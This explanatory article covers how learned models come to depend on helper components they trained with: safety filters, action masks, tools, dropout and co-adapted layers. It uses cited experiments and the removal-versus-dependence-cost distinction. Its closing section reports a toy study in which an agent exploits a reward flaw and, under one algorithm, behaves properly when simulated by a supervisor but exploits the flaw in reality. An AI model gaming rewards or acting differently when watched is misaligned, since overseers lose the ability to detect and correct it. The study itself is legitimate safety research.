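# Learned models that come to depend on a helper component they were trained with

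## What a helper is and how dependence on it is measured

Developers often train a machine-learning model alongside another component that makes the task easier or safer. This component may be a filter that blocks dangerous moves, a program that runs code, a store of documents or a hint in the prompt. Developers may later remove it because it is too slow to run in practice, or replace it with a new version, or somebody may tamper with its output. How well the model works after that depends partly on what it learned, or never had to learn, while it trained with the component.

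In a simple example from *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026), simulated teams of robots learned to cross an arena without hitting obstacles or each other. During training, a safety filter checked the moves the robots proposed and changed unsafe ones as little as possible to make them safe. The filter is awkward to keep after training because it needs every robot's state and proposed move, and for a team of twenty its calculation takes 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between control decisions. The experimenters therefore switched it off. In tests with three robots and four obstacles, robots trained with soft actor-critic, a standard learning method, then collided in 98.3% of episodes, although all of them reached their goals. The filter had turned many different bad proposals into the same safe move, which hid the consequences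 of the bad ones, and it had kept near-collisions out of the training data.

Every policy in the comparison learned from the filter in some form, so the 98.3% does not show how much harm training behind a filter does. Robots trained without a filter might collide less often, or just as often. Finding out requires testing a group of such robots, and much of the research on helpers does not include one.

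### Helpers and what they act on

A helper is anything outside the model, or any separable part of it, that shapes the model's inputs, outputs or learning signal during training. A part is separable if an engineer can remove or replace it and still run the rest of the model.

| What the helper acts on | Examples | What goes when the helper goes |
|---|---|---|
| The model's inputs | A hint in the prompt; text retrieved from a document store | Information about the task |
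| The model's outputs | A mask that rules out invalid actions; a safety filter | Correction of bad choices |
| The model's environment | A code interpreter; a harness, meaning the software that supplies an agent with prompts, tools and stopping rules | Ways of acting and of getting feedback |
| The model's internals | A normalisation layer, which rescales the signals inside a network | A signal that other parts of the network are tuned to |

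A teacher model acts on the learning signal, since another model learns to imitate its answers. The teacher is normally absent by design once the student model is in use. Some helpers fit two categories. For example, a tool belongs to the environment, but its description is part of the prompt and therefore an input.

### A short vocabulary of training

A neural network contains many numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts them so that the network's outputs do better on some measure. The gradient gives the direction of each adjustment. For each weight, it lists the rate at which the measure would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly.

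In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent tries actions without being given the right answers, and training makes the actions that earn reward more probable. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses its next action. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through a small example in which a policy gives each of four actions a probability of 0.25. The agent tries the first action and earns a reward of 1. The gradient is then +0.75 for the number that sets the first action's probability and −0.25 for each of the other three, so a step along it makes the first action more likely and the rest less likely. A helper that changes which actions the agent tries, or what they earn, also changes the gradient and therefore the policy's weights.

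Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already has general abilities, usually on narrower material. In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned general language models on about 6,700 recorded demonstrations of machine-learning work, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. In the demonstrations, a stronger model used diagnostic tools to inspect data and check code. Its prompt included task-specific guidance, which the experimenters deleted from the recordings before training the smaller models on them. The training therefore involved two helpers, the tools and the guidance, and only the guidance was certain to be missing later.

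Distillation means training a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher, which need not be a neural network. Gadipudi and colleagues used their safety filter as the teacher. They made up situations in which robots were about to collide, computed the filter's corrected move in each, and trained the policy to copy it. Adding this step to the learning method reduced the share of episodes with collisions from 98.3% to zero in that setting.

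Finally, training involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the data. A random seed is the number that fixes these random choices, and researchers repeat a run with several seeds to see how much of a result is due to chance, which is sometimes a good deal. *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (Willems, Sun and Schuller, 2026) describes a network built from separate modules, with a learned rhythm that regulates how strongly the modules exchange messages. Freezing the rhythm after training cut accuracy on one task by an average of 42.7 percentage points over five seeds. The standard deviation was 25.4 points, so a single run would have been a poor guide to the size of the loss.

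### Removal, swap and corruption

After training, a helper can be removed, swapped or corrupted. A swap replaces it with another helper of the same kind, such as a different harness or document store. A corrupted helper is still there, but its output is wrong, scrambled or planted by an attacker.

Moon and Brenner (2026) used all three methods in *Does a prosody-trained representation help beyond trainable fusion?* They gave a speech recogniser an extra input that described the pitch, voicing and loudness of the speech every 20 milliseconds. After training, they replaced this description with zeros (removal), with the description of a different recording (swap), or with the right description shuffled in time (corruption). The table gives the rise in word error rate, roughly the percentage of words the system gets wrong, on three collections of recorded speech.

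| Change to the extra input | Buckeye (conversation) | Switchboard (telephone) | AMI (meetings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal: all zeros | +4.85 | +16.93 | +12.77 |
| Swap: another recording's description | +0.42 | +1.06 | +1.01 |
| Corruption: shuffled in time | +0.17 | +0.30 | +0.35 |

Replacing the description with zeros did far more damage than swapping in a description of a different recording. This is probably because the recogniser was never trained on all-zero inputs, whereas the wrong description resembled its training inputs. Moon and Brenner therefore treat the zeros as a sanity check and give more weight to the swap.

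So a removal is well defined only once the experimenter has decided what takes the helper's place. The choice matters for tools as well. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images and can call a tool to zoom in. When both the tool and its description were removed, one model answered 48.4% of questions correctly and another 53.0%. When the tool was forbidden but its description stayed in the prompt, the same models fell to 42.6% and 40.0%. Measuring removal the second way would therefore attribute losses to the missing tool that the leftover description caused.

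### The four-cell comparison

Two choices define a full experiment: whether the model trains with the helper, and whether the test includes it. That makes four cells. Write S(with, without) for the score of a model that trained with the helper and took the test without it, and likewise for the other three. Two differences then matter:

Removal drop = S(with, with) − S(with, without)

Dependence cost = S(without, without) − S(with, without)

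The removal drop compares one model with itself under two test conditions. The dependence cost compares two models under the same condition, both working alone. A positive dependence cost means that the helper left the model worse at working alone than it would otherwise have been. (Where the score is an error rate, the signs turn round.)

In a hypothetical example, one model learns to answer questions with access to a document store, and a second learns from the same questions without one.

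| Invented scores | Tested with the store | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the store | 90 | 60 |
| Trained without it | 62 | 50 |

The removal drop is 90 − 60 = 30 points, which looks like heavy dependence. But the dependence cost is 50 − 60 = −10, so training with the store left the model better at working alone, perhaps because the documents helped it learn more from each question. If the second model had scored 75 without the store instead of 50, the removal drop would still be 30, but the dependence cost would be +15.

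A line of algebra shows why the two can part company. Subtract the second formula from the first and S(with, without) cancels:

Removal drop = dependence cost + [S(with, with) − S(without, without)]

The bracket is the net gain from having the helper throughout compared with never having it. In the first version of the example, it is 40 points, so the drop is 40 − 10 = 30 points. An effective helper therefore produces a large removal drop even if it has done the model no harm. The removal drop measures dependence only when the bracket is close to zero.

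In real experiments, the dependence cost can be negative or positive, even with the same helper and learning method. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to gather resources in a small strategy game, with a mask that ruled out many invalid actions. On the largest map, the agents earned 40 points with the mask and 17.4 after its removal, a removal drop of 22.6. Agents that had never had a mask, and instead lost points for invalid actions, earned 0.5 at the best penalty setting because they had almost nothing to learn from. The dependence cost was therefore −16.9. On the smallest map, the masked agents fell from 40 to 33.5 when the mask was removed, and the best never-masked agents earned 40, so the dependence cost was 6.5.

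In the speech experiment the bracket is almost zero. Moon and Brenner also trained a recogniser of identical design whose extra input was zero from the start, and it scored within a tenth of a point of the one with the real description on all three collections. The formula therefore gives dependence costs of about 4.9, 16.8 and 12.8 points, nearly the same as the removal drops. The recogniser had come to rely on an input that did not improve its results, though the caution about unfamiliar zeros applies to these costs too.

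Whether such reliance is a fault depends on whether the helper remains in use after training. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) acknowledge in *Safety Filtering While Training* that an agent may come to depend on its filter, but they don't consider this a problem as long as the filter stays on.

### What the missing cells hide

Research on people who use AI faces the same difficulty. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a measure called Tool-Removal Cost for people who check claims with an AI system. It is their accuracy with the system minus their accuracy without it, after a period of practice. Trattner stresses that, despite its name, the measure shows what the tool adds at that moment and is not evidence of dependence or lost skill. A separate measure compares how well people later judge new claims without help, after different kinds of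 practice. Suppose people who practised with AI later judge 70% of claims correctly, people who practised without it also judge 70% correctly, and people who did not practise judge 60% correctly. Practice with AI then appears no better or worse than practice without it, and ten percentage points better than no practice.

The same lesson applies to models. A model "trained without the helper" should get the same data and the same amount of training, with only the helper missing. Ma and colleagues made this comparison for their zoom tool. Tested without the tool, models that had trained with it scored 0.636 and 0.681, and models that had gone through the same RL procedure without it scored 0.644 and 0.678. The dependence costs are therefore 0.008 and −0.003, both close to zero.

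A common substitute for the proper control is the model before training. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reports that tool-trained language models, tested without tools on school mathematics problems, scored 91.4 and 85.6, against 91.6 and 85.3 for their starting versions, and concludes that its way of teaching tool use creates no tool dependence. These scores show only that the models did not get worse. If the same effort had gone into training without tools, the scores might have risen, and the loss from dependence would be the size of that missed improvement.

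The gap between the two controls can be wide. Before Yu and colleagues trained it, their larger model solved 34.4% of tasks without the diagnostic tools. After fine-tuning and RL with the tools, it solved 69.2% with them and 51.2% without them. The removal drop was 18 points, even though the model had become much better at working alone. These three figures don't show whether an equal amount of RL without the tools would have taken it above or below 51.2%.

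Neither formula uses the cell for a model trained without the helper and tested with it, but this cell shows how much the helper improves a model that has not trained with it. Before training, access to the diagnostic tools raised that same model's success by only 1.2 points, from 34.4% to 35.6%. This suggests that the later 18-point removal drop mostly reflects skill in using the tools, which the model acquired in training and could not apply without them. For the fine-tuning stage alone, Yu and colleagues ran all four combinations. With the tools available at test, demonstrations that included them beat demonstrations collected without them by 5.2 points for the larger model and 13.2 for the smaller, although part of that advantage may come from the guidance that accompanied the tool demonstrations.

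Few studies fill every cell. Ma and colleagues observe that evaluations in tool-use research on images typically report accuracy with the tool available, which fills one cell. A study that also tests without the tool fills two cells and can report a removal drop, but these results still cannot show dependence. The following sections therefore state which cells each study filled.

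## Why training together makes parts depend on each other

Training can make a model depend on its helper in two ways. The model may fit itself to details of that helper and so work badly with any other, or it may never learn to do what the helper does for it. Most evidence for the first comes from experiments on the parts of a single neural network, with one part treated as the helper. The clearest evidence for the second comes from action masks, which stop an agent from choosing invalid actions.

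### Parts that fit each other's quirks

The gradient for each weight is computed with all the other weights held fixed, so training improves each part for use with the other parts as they currently are, including their faults.

Suppose a network has only two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by a and then by b. Its task is to return the input unchanged, so any pair with a × b = 1 is perfect. One training run might end at a = 2 and b = 0.5, and another at a = 0.5 and b = 2. Both networks work, but a network that combines the first run's a with the second run's b multiplies its input by 4, because each weight was trained to fit the other weight from its own run.

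This mutual fit is called co-adaptation. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) treated it as a cause of poor performance on new data. A feature detector is a unit in the network that responds to some pattern in the input, such as a pen stroke in a handwritten digit. One detector may be useful only because several specific others correct its mistakes. When the network is large and the training examples are few, many settings of the weights fit the examples almost perfectly. In nearly all of those settings, the detectors work together well on the training examples but less well on new ones, which is called overfitting.

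Their remedy was dropout, which switches off each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) with a probability of 0.5 each time the network sees a training example. A unit can then no longer depend on particular other units, so it has to learn something that helps in many different combinations. After training, all the units stay on, and their outgoing weights are halved because twice as many units are active. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, dropout in one layer cut the error rate from 48.6% to 42.4%. Dropout also cut the error from 22.7% to 19.7% on a speech benchmark, and from 31.05% to 29.62% in sorting Reuters news stories by topic. Hinton and colleagues compared the method to an evolutionary theory that sexual reproduction breaks up sets of co-adapted genes and so favours functions that need only a few genes to work together.

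These gains are indirect evidence of co-adaptation, because Hinton and colleagues also describe dropout as a computationally efficient way to average the predictions of a huge number of networks, and averaging tends to reduce error whether or not the units depended on each other. They also inspected what the units of a digit-reading network had learned. The features learned with dropout were simple and looked like strokes, while those learned without it were hard to interpret. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) gave both explanations again in *Dropout*, writing that dropout trains a vast number of thinned-out networks and keeps units "from co-adapting too much".

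Developers of the largest language models have since stopped using dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) report in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* that the usual rate fell from 0.5 to 0.1 in models such as BERT and GPT-2, and that dropout is not mentioned in the reports on the more recent LLaMA models. These models typically see each training text only once, so they have little chance to overfit. Liu and colleagues trained language models of up to 1.4 billion weights with and without dropout. Those trained without it predicted text better and did better on tests of grammar and question answering, and one method for overwriting a stored fact worked on them more often. Liu and colleagues suspect that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact. Extra copies should protect the fact if part of the network is removed, but the experiments tested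 only complete models.

### Networks cut apart and rejoined

A more direct test of co-adaptation is to keep one part of a trained network and train a replacement for the rest. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, did this with eight-layer networks that sorted photographs into 500 classes with 62.5% accuracy. They kept the weights in the first few layers of a trained network fixed, reset all the layers above to random weights, and retrained those upper layers on the same task.

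The original network's upper layers worked well with the frozen lower layers, so the rebuilt network could match the original if retraining found an equally good set. It did match when the cut came after layer 1 or 2. Performance dropped when the cut came after layer 3, and dropped most after layers 4 and 5, but the loss had almost vanished by layers 6 and 7. Yosinski and colleagues attribute the loss to "fragile co-adapted features", meaning that the two halves had adapted to each other during training and that retraining the upper half alone could not restore the match. There is less to relearn near the output, which would explain why the loss was smaller there. When they let the copied layers change as well, the loss disappeared.

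They also took the frozen layers from a network trained on different classes. With seven copied layers, accuracy was 8 percentage points below the baseline when the two sets of classes were similar, and 25 points below when one set held man-made objects and the other natural ones. Not all of that is co-adaptation. For similar classes, the broken fit between layers caused most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, but at layers 6 and 7 the main trouble was that the copied features suited the wrong classes. A failed transplant is therefore ambiguous unless the experimenter also transplants layers back into their own task. (Each network took nine and a half days to train, so each of these results rests on few runs.)

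Yosinski and colleagues let the new partner adapt, but Gygli, Uijlings and Ferrari (2021), in *Towards Reusable Network Components by Learning Compatible Representations*, tested recombined networks without any adaptation. They separately trained two image classifiers of the same design on two collections of pictures with nine classes in common. They split each network into a feature extractor, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a head, which turns the list into a class. Then they joined each extractor to the other network's head. The recombined networks scored 10.6%, about the same as guessing, while the intact ones scored 85.6%.

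Networks that combine one model's feature extractor with another model's head make random or systematically wrong predictions. Two separately trained extractors generally respond to different patterns and scale their outputs differently. Even where they compute the same feature, it appears at different positions in their outputs, and the head's weights are tied to position.

Much of the mismatch comes from arbitrary choices each network makes during training, though, and sharing starting weights or training tasks reduces it. When both networks started from identical random weights, the recombined score rose to 25.1%. Gygli and colleagues then added two extra training tasks whose heads the networks shared, which pushed both extractors towards features that one head could use. The score reached 76.7%, and neither network got worse at its own task. Starting both networks from the same pretrained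 weights gave 74.3% without any extra task. Networks that had already been pretrained separately were harder to make compatible. One of the shared tasks produced a score of 50.1% when the two networks started from different random weights, but only 19.7% when they started from different pretrained ones.

This suggests that the damage from swapping a helper depends on where the replacement came from. A new version that developers made by training the old one further may work with the model immediately, while one they trained from scratch may not work with it at all, even if it is just as good by itself.

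Parts of a model can train together for a whole run without becoming indispensable to each other, and some matter much less than others. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset layers of trained image networks to their starting weights. For many layers, resetting one at a time reduced accuracy only a little. Resetting about half the layers of one network together did far less damage when they grouped the layers carefully than when they grouped them naively. On a dataset of small images, networks trained without those layers performed similarly.

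### Computation that layers produce only together

Transplants reveal joint work by what breaks. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured it directly in language models. Each layer of such a model adds an update to a running list of numbers, h. Write g₁(h) and g₂(h) for the updates of two successive layers. The second layer does not receive h itself, because the first has already changed it to h + g₁(h). The joint part of their work is the difference this makes to the second layer's update:

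joint part = g₂(h + g₁(h)) − g₂(h)

If the second layer would add the same update with or without the first, the joint part is zero and the layers are only in sequence. As an invented example with single numbers, suppose h is 2, the first layer adds 3, and the second adds the square of whatever it receives. The second layer would add 4 alone but adds 25 after the first layer, so the joint part, which exists only because both layers are present, is 21. For three or more layers, Kim and Lim ran every subset of the group and subtracted what the smaller subsets accounted for. They then divided the size of the remainder by the size of the last layer's actual update.

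The joint part grew during training in all 35 combinations of seven models and five group sizes, from two to six adjacent layers. In Pythia-6.9B, an openly released model with 6.9 billion weights, it rose from 0.30 to 0.54 for pairs of layers and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. (It can exceed 1 because it is not a share of the update.) In a smaller Pythia model, the growth became clear only after about 2.1 billion tokens, or word pieces, of training text.

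The joint part also affects what the model does. Kim and Lim deleted it during a run and compared the damage with the effect of deleting a random quantity of the same size at the same point. Deleting the joint part of three layers in Pythia-6.9B multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 809, while the random deletion doubled it. The joint deletion did more harm in all 35 combinations, though the margins were narrow in Amber-7B, with factors of 1.1 and 1.04 for groups of four.

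Ordinary training therefore makes layers more interdependent, even when no one intends it. The measurements cover only adjacent layers. Removing a layer with a small joint part may still do a lot of damage, because the layer may do a great deal by itself. Kim and Lim also do not establish whether the joint work makes models better or only accompanies the learning of multi-step tasks. If deleting a part damages a trained model, the model was using that part, but only models trained without it can show whether the task required it.

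### Relied on or needed

Willems and colleagues compared their modular network, whose learned rhythm they had frozen, with new networks trained without a rhythm. The new networks used the content of the modules to regulate messages between them. The table gives average accuracy over five seeds on questions about simple shapes and on questions about pairs of objects that never appeared together in training.

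| Training and test | Shapes | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with the rhythm | 91.9% | 72.9% |
| Trained with it, rhythm frozen for the test | 49.2% | 50.1% |
| Trained with it, all modules set to the same rhythm for the test | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| Trained and tested with content-based messages | 90.7% | 70.2% |

Freezing the rhythm reduced the networks' accuracy to about what they could have scored without learning the tasks. That baseline is 49.4% on the shapes task, the score of a model that sees only the question, and 50% on the other task, the score from guessing. Yet networks trained without the rhythm scored within a few points of those trained with it, and the gap was no larger than the variation between seeds.

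A model relies on a part if its score falls when the part is removed, and the removal drop measures that fall. The task needs the part if models trained without it cannot do as well. The bracketed term in the earlier formula, S(with, with) − S(without, without), measures that difference. On the shapes task, the removal drop is 42.7 points and the bracketed term is 1.2, so the dependence cost is 41.5. The networks therefore relied almost completely on the rhythm, although the task hardly needed it. However, the control networks had a substitute for the rhythm, so they show only that the modules could do without this way of directing messages. The modules may still need some way to direct them.

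Two further tests narrow down what the networks relied on. Swapping the modules' starting rhythms while each kept its own content lowered performance on the shapes task by only 5.6 points. Swapping both rhythm and content, so that each module received another's region of the picture, lowered it by 31.9 points. Each module had specialised, and the rest of the network had learned to take that module's results from a particular place.

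A small drop in performance after removing a component can mislead in the opposite direction, by making the component look less important than it is. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, discuss how the language model GPT-2 small completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives somebody a drink. Three attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, help the model write "Mary". In the intact model, the score for "Mary" exceeds the score for "John" by 2.57. Switching off the three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads take over immediately, without any retraining. Switching off all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. GPT-2 was trained with a dropout rate of 0.1, which may have encouraged these backups, but Gong and colleagues found signs of the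 same pattern in eight other models.

### What the helper handles, the model never learns

Replacing an action mask with another program that enforces the same rules would not affect the agent, because the mask has no quirks for the agent to adapt to. An agent trained with a mask can still do badly without one, because it gets no learning signal for the actions the mask rules out.

The earlier example from Huang and Ontañón, with four equally likely actions, shows how. The policy gives each action a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

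probability of action i = exp(lᵢ) / [exp(l₁) + exp(l₂) + exp(l₃) + exp(l₄)]

Suppose an agent chooses among four actions whose logits are all 1, so each action has a probability of 0.25. When the agent tries an action and earns a reward of 1, the gradient for that action's logit is one minus the action's probability. The gradient for each other logit is the negative of its own action's probability. If the third action is invalid, the mask replaces its logit with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the softmax. The third action's probability then drops to practically zero, and the other three rise to a third each.

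| | Action 1 (chosen) | Action 2 | Action 3 (invalid) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without the mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient without the mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with the mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient with the mask | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The gradient for the invalid action is zero, and it stays zero however many times the agent meets the situation.

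After one step of size 1 along the masked gradient, the logits are 1.67, 0.67, 1 and 0.67. If the mask is then removed, the probabilities are about 44%, 16%, 23% and 16%. The invalid action, at 23%, is now the second most likely choice, although nothing in training favoured it. The same step along the unmasked gradient would have left it at 17%. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026), a study of factory scheduling, derives the same zero gradient and notes an odd implication of its analysis, that training penalises a valid action that turns out badly more than an impossible one.

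Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked gradient is a correct policy gradient, but it is the gradient of the policy that the network and the mask form together. Training therefore improves the pair, and the calculation doesn't account for how the network would perform alone. In a real network the actions also share weights, so a masked action's logit still changes as training adjusts the others, but the change is unrelated to whether the action is valid.

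### Taking the mask away

Huang and Ontañón tested the consequences in the strategy game µRTS. A worker gathers resources and carries them to a base, earning one point for each pick-up and each delivery, in games of at most 200 steps. They trained agents for 500,000 steps on square maps of four sizes, with four seeds for each condition. At each step, an agent must choose the square of the unit to command. Usually two squares hold a usable unit, so a random choice has a 2 in 16 chance of finding one on the smallest map and a 2 in 576 chance on the largest. The mask ruled out invalid units and attack targets, but not other mistakes.

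In training, the agents without a mask lost 1, 0.1, 0.01 or 0 points for each invalid action, depending on the setting. The table shows their scores at the best of the four settings and at a penalty of zero, with the dependence cost calculated from each.

| Map | Mask throughout | Mask removed | Never masked, best penalty | Never masked, no penalty | Dependence cost, best penalty | Dependence cost, no penalty |
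|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.00 | 33.53 | 40.00 | 30.25 | +6.47 | −3.28 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.00 | 25.93 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −25.43 | −25.68 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.00 | 17.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −16.32 | −16.32 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.00 | 17.37 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −16.87 | −16.87 |

Removing the mask reduced the agents' performance more on larger maps, where it had been hiding more invalid choices. On the 16 × 16 map, they chose an invalid unit about 165 times per game, wasting most of their moves. They still earned 17 points, so they had learned to gather resources, and their main problem was choosing squares they could not command.

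On the smallest map, whether training with the mask seems to have hurt the agents depends on which control they are compared with. After the mask was removed, the masked agents did worse than agents trained with a penalty of 0.01, but those agents had a different reward, which gave them direct feedback on which actions were invalid. The masked agents did slightly better than the agents with no penalty, which had trained on the same reward. With four seeds and the best of four penalties chosen for the comparison, the experiment is weak evidence that the mask did any harm there.

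On the other maps, agents that trained with the mask and then lost it clearly did much better than the controls, which never had it. But the gap is large because the controls learned nothing, so it does not show how the masked agents would compare with agents that had mastered these larger maps in some other way.

Huang and Ontañón also tried a version that might have restored the missing signal. The mask still determined which actions the agent could take, but the gradient came from the unmasked probabilities, so training made invalid actions less likely. With the mask on, these agents scored 38.5 to 40 points on the three larger maps. On the smallest they scored 59.61, because they learned to cross the map for extra resources. However, their policies changed very sharply between updates, which could cause problems on harder tasks. Huang and Ontañón did not run these agents without the mask,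 so it is unknown whether the agents depended on it less.

### Why agents without a mask learned so little

The controls may have failed because valid choices were so rare. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) describe another possible cause in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. For example, an agent might start in a corridor with a staircase at the far end. The action "descend" does nothing in the corridor, so training there keeps lowering its logit. The network uses the same weights for every square, so the logit also falls for the staircase, which the agent has not yet reached. By the time the agent gets there, it may almost never try "descend", the action it needs.

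Zabounidis and colleagues prove a limit on that action's probability at the staircase:

probability ≤ e^(−K) / n

Here n is the number of actions, and K is the total suppression, which grows with each training step. With ten actions and K = 5, the probability is below 0.07%. The proof assumes that the invalid action is always worse than some valid one, that the network represents the staircase and the corridor somewhat similarly, and that logits depend linearly on that representation. Deep networks are more complicated, but in those that Zabounidis and colleagues measured, the representations stayed correlated at 0.4 to 0.8 throughout training. A common remedy is to reward the agent for varying its choices, which keeps the probability above a minimum but slows learning.

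A mask prevents this suppression. It makes the gradient for "descend" zero in the corridor, so training on corridor squares doesn't lower the "descend" logit at the staircase. But the zero gradient also means that the network isn't trained to distinguish staircases from corridors. The same mechanism therefore causes both the benefit during training and the weakness afterwards, which helps to explain how one helper can produce both a large removal drop and a strongly negative dependence cost.

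If the missing signal causes the weakness, supplying it should help. Zabounidis and colleagues kept the mask but also trained the network to predict from its observations which actions were valid. The correlation between its representations of valid and invalid situations fell from about 0.8 to about 0.4. In exploration games, the performance of agents trained with the mask alone collapsed when it was removed. Agents also trained to predict valid actions could use their own predictions as a mask, and scored 43.2 that way, compared with 43.9 with the real mask.

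This works because an agent can observe whether it is standing on a staircase. If a helper supplies information that the model cannot observe, as some teachers do in distillation, no predictor can fully replace it. A predicted mask can also be wrong. This matters little for ordinary movement, but a mistake about a rare action such as descending can keep the agent from reaching the rest of the game.

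## Safety filters in reinforcement learning and what happens when they are switched off

Most safety filters check an action after the policy proposes it and either let it through or replace it, whereas an action mask removes invalid options before the policy chooses. With these filters, each training step involves two actions, the one the policy proposed and the one the agent carried out. How well the agent performs without the filter depends partly on which of the two the learning algorithm uses.

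### One step of filtered training

Suppose a drone is flying towards a wall. The policy reads the drone's position and speed and proposes to accelerate. The filter uses a model of the drone's motion to check whether the drone would hit the wall and whether, after this step, it could still stop in time. If the proposal fails the check, the filter substitutes a safe action, such as braking. The environment then returns a reward and a new state. The algorithm stores a record of the step and later uses it to adjust the policy.

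Filters differ in how they correct an agent's proposed action. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) compares two designs. A simplex filter does nothing until the agent is about to leave the safe region, then hands control to a simple backup controller. An active set-invariance filter changes the proposed action only as much as needed to keep the agent safe.

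The stored record contains the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The next state always results from the executed action, but the developer can choose which action to record. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey and benchmark, distinguishes four options.

| Option | Action in the record | Reward in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Proposed | As earned |
| Adaption penalty | Proposed | As earned, minus a penalty if the proposal was unsafe |
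| Safe action | Executed | As earned |
| Both | Two records for each unsafe proposal, one with each action | Penalty on the proposed action only |

The learning method limits which action can be stored for training. On-policy methods learn only from the current policy's choices, so according to *Safety Filtering While Training*, they must store the action the policy proposed. Off-policy methods can also learn from actions from other sources, including the filter's corrections.

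### Why unsafe proposals look harmless

If the training records store the proposed action instead of the one the filter allowed, they don't show that the proposal was dangerous. In a hypothetical example, a robot near an obstacle can propose any forward speed up to 2 metres per second, but the filter limits it to 0.5. Proposals of 0.5, 1 and 2 all produce the same movement and the same reward, so the algorithm can't learn from these records to prefer 0.5. In open space, where the filter doesn't intervene, moving faster earns more reward. A neural network that generalises from open space may therefore rate a speed of 2 highest near the obstacle too, and the robot would then crash with the filter off.

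Gadipudi and colleagues tested implicit Q-learning, which avoids this problem. It trains the policy to imitate the executed actions, giving more weight to those that turned out well, and never searches for the proposal with the highest estimated value. Without the filter, three robots trained this way collided in 8.0% of episodes, compared with 98.3% for soft actor-critic. The algorithms also differ in other ways, so how they choose actions may not explain the whole improvement.

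The remaining collisions point to a second problem. A filtered agent rarely comes close to a collision, so its training data includes few of the dangerous states it would need to learn from. Once the filter is off, a small steering error can take a robot into such a state, where its next action may be just as poor. When Gadipudi and colleagues ran the three-robot policies on teams of sixteen, those trained with implicit Q-learning and soft actor-critic both had a collision in every episode. Distilling the filter into the policy reduced the share of episodes with a collision to 7.0% and 13.0%, respectively.

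The filter's design affects the range of situations the agent encounters in training. Hamilton and colleagues found that simplex filters were better for training agents that would later run without a filter, and they suggest this is because these filters intervene late, which leaves the agent more room to explore. A filter that keeps steering the agent away from the safety boundary produces more repetitive data.

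### Which algorithms ignore overrides

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyzes what different learning algorithms do when something else changes their actions. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. This model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P_S(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less.

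Their Modified-Action Markov Decision Process adds one more element:

P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π

Without a filter, P_A is the probability that the policy chooses action a. A filter sets P_A to zero for unsafe actions. Because P_A depends on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects how the agent would behave in other situations before letting it act.

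Many algorithms estimate a value Q(s, a), the total discounted reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate for the executed action towards the reward just received plus γ times the value of the next state. The algorithms differ in how they calculate that next value:

- Q-learning uses the highest Q of any action in the next state, whether or not the agent could carry it out.
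- Virtual Sarsa draws an action from the policy and uses its Q.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the Q of the action that the agent actually carries out there, after any override.

The equations that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa solve do not include P_A, which describes how the agent's actions are overridden. Langlois and Everitt prove that, under certain conditions, both algorithms converge to the policy that would be best if nothing ever overrode the agent. Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides of future actions but not of the current one. Evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by the total reward they earn, account for all overrides.

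A small test environment shows the difference. An agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it is placed in the other one. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in that simulation, the supervisor makes the agent abort, with a penalty of 3. The average rewards in the table follow from these rules.

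| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

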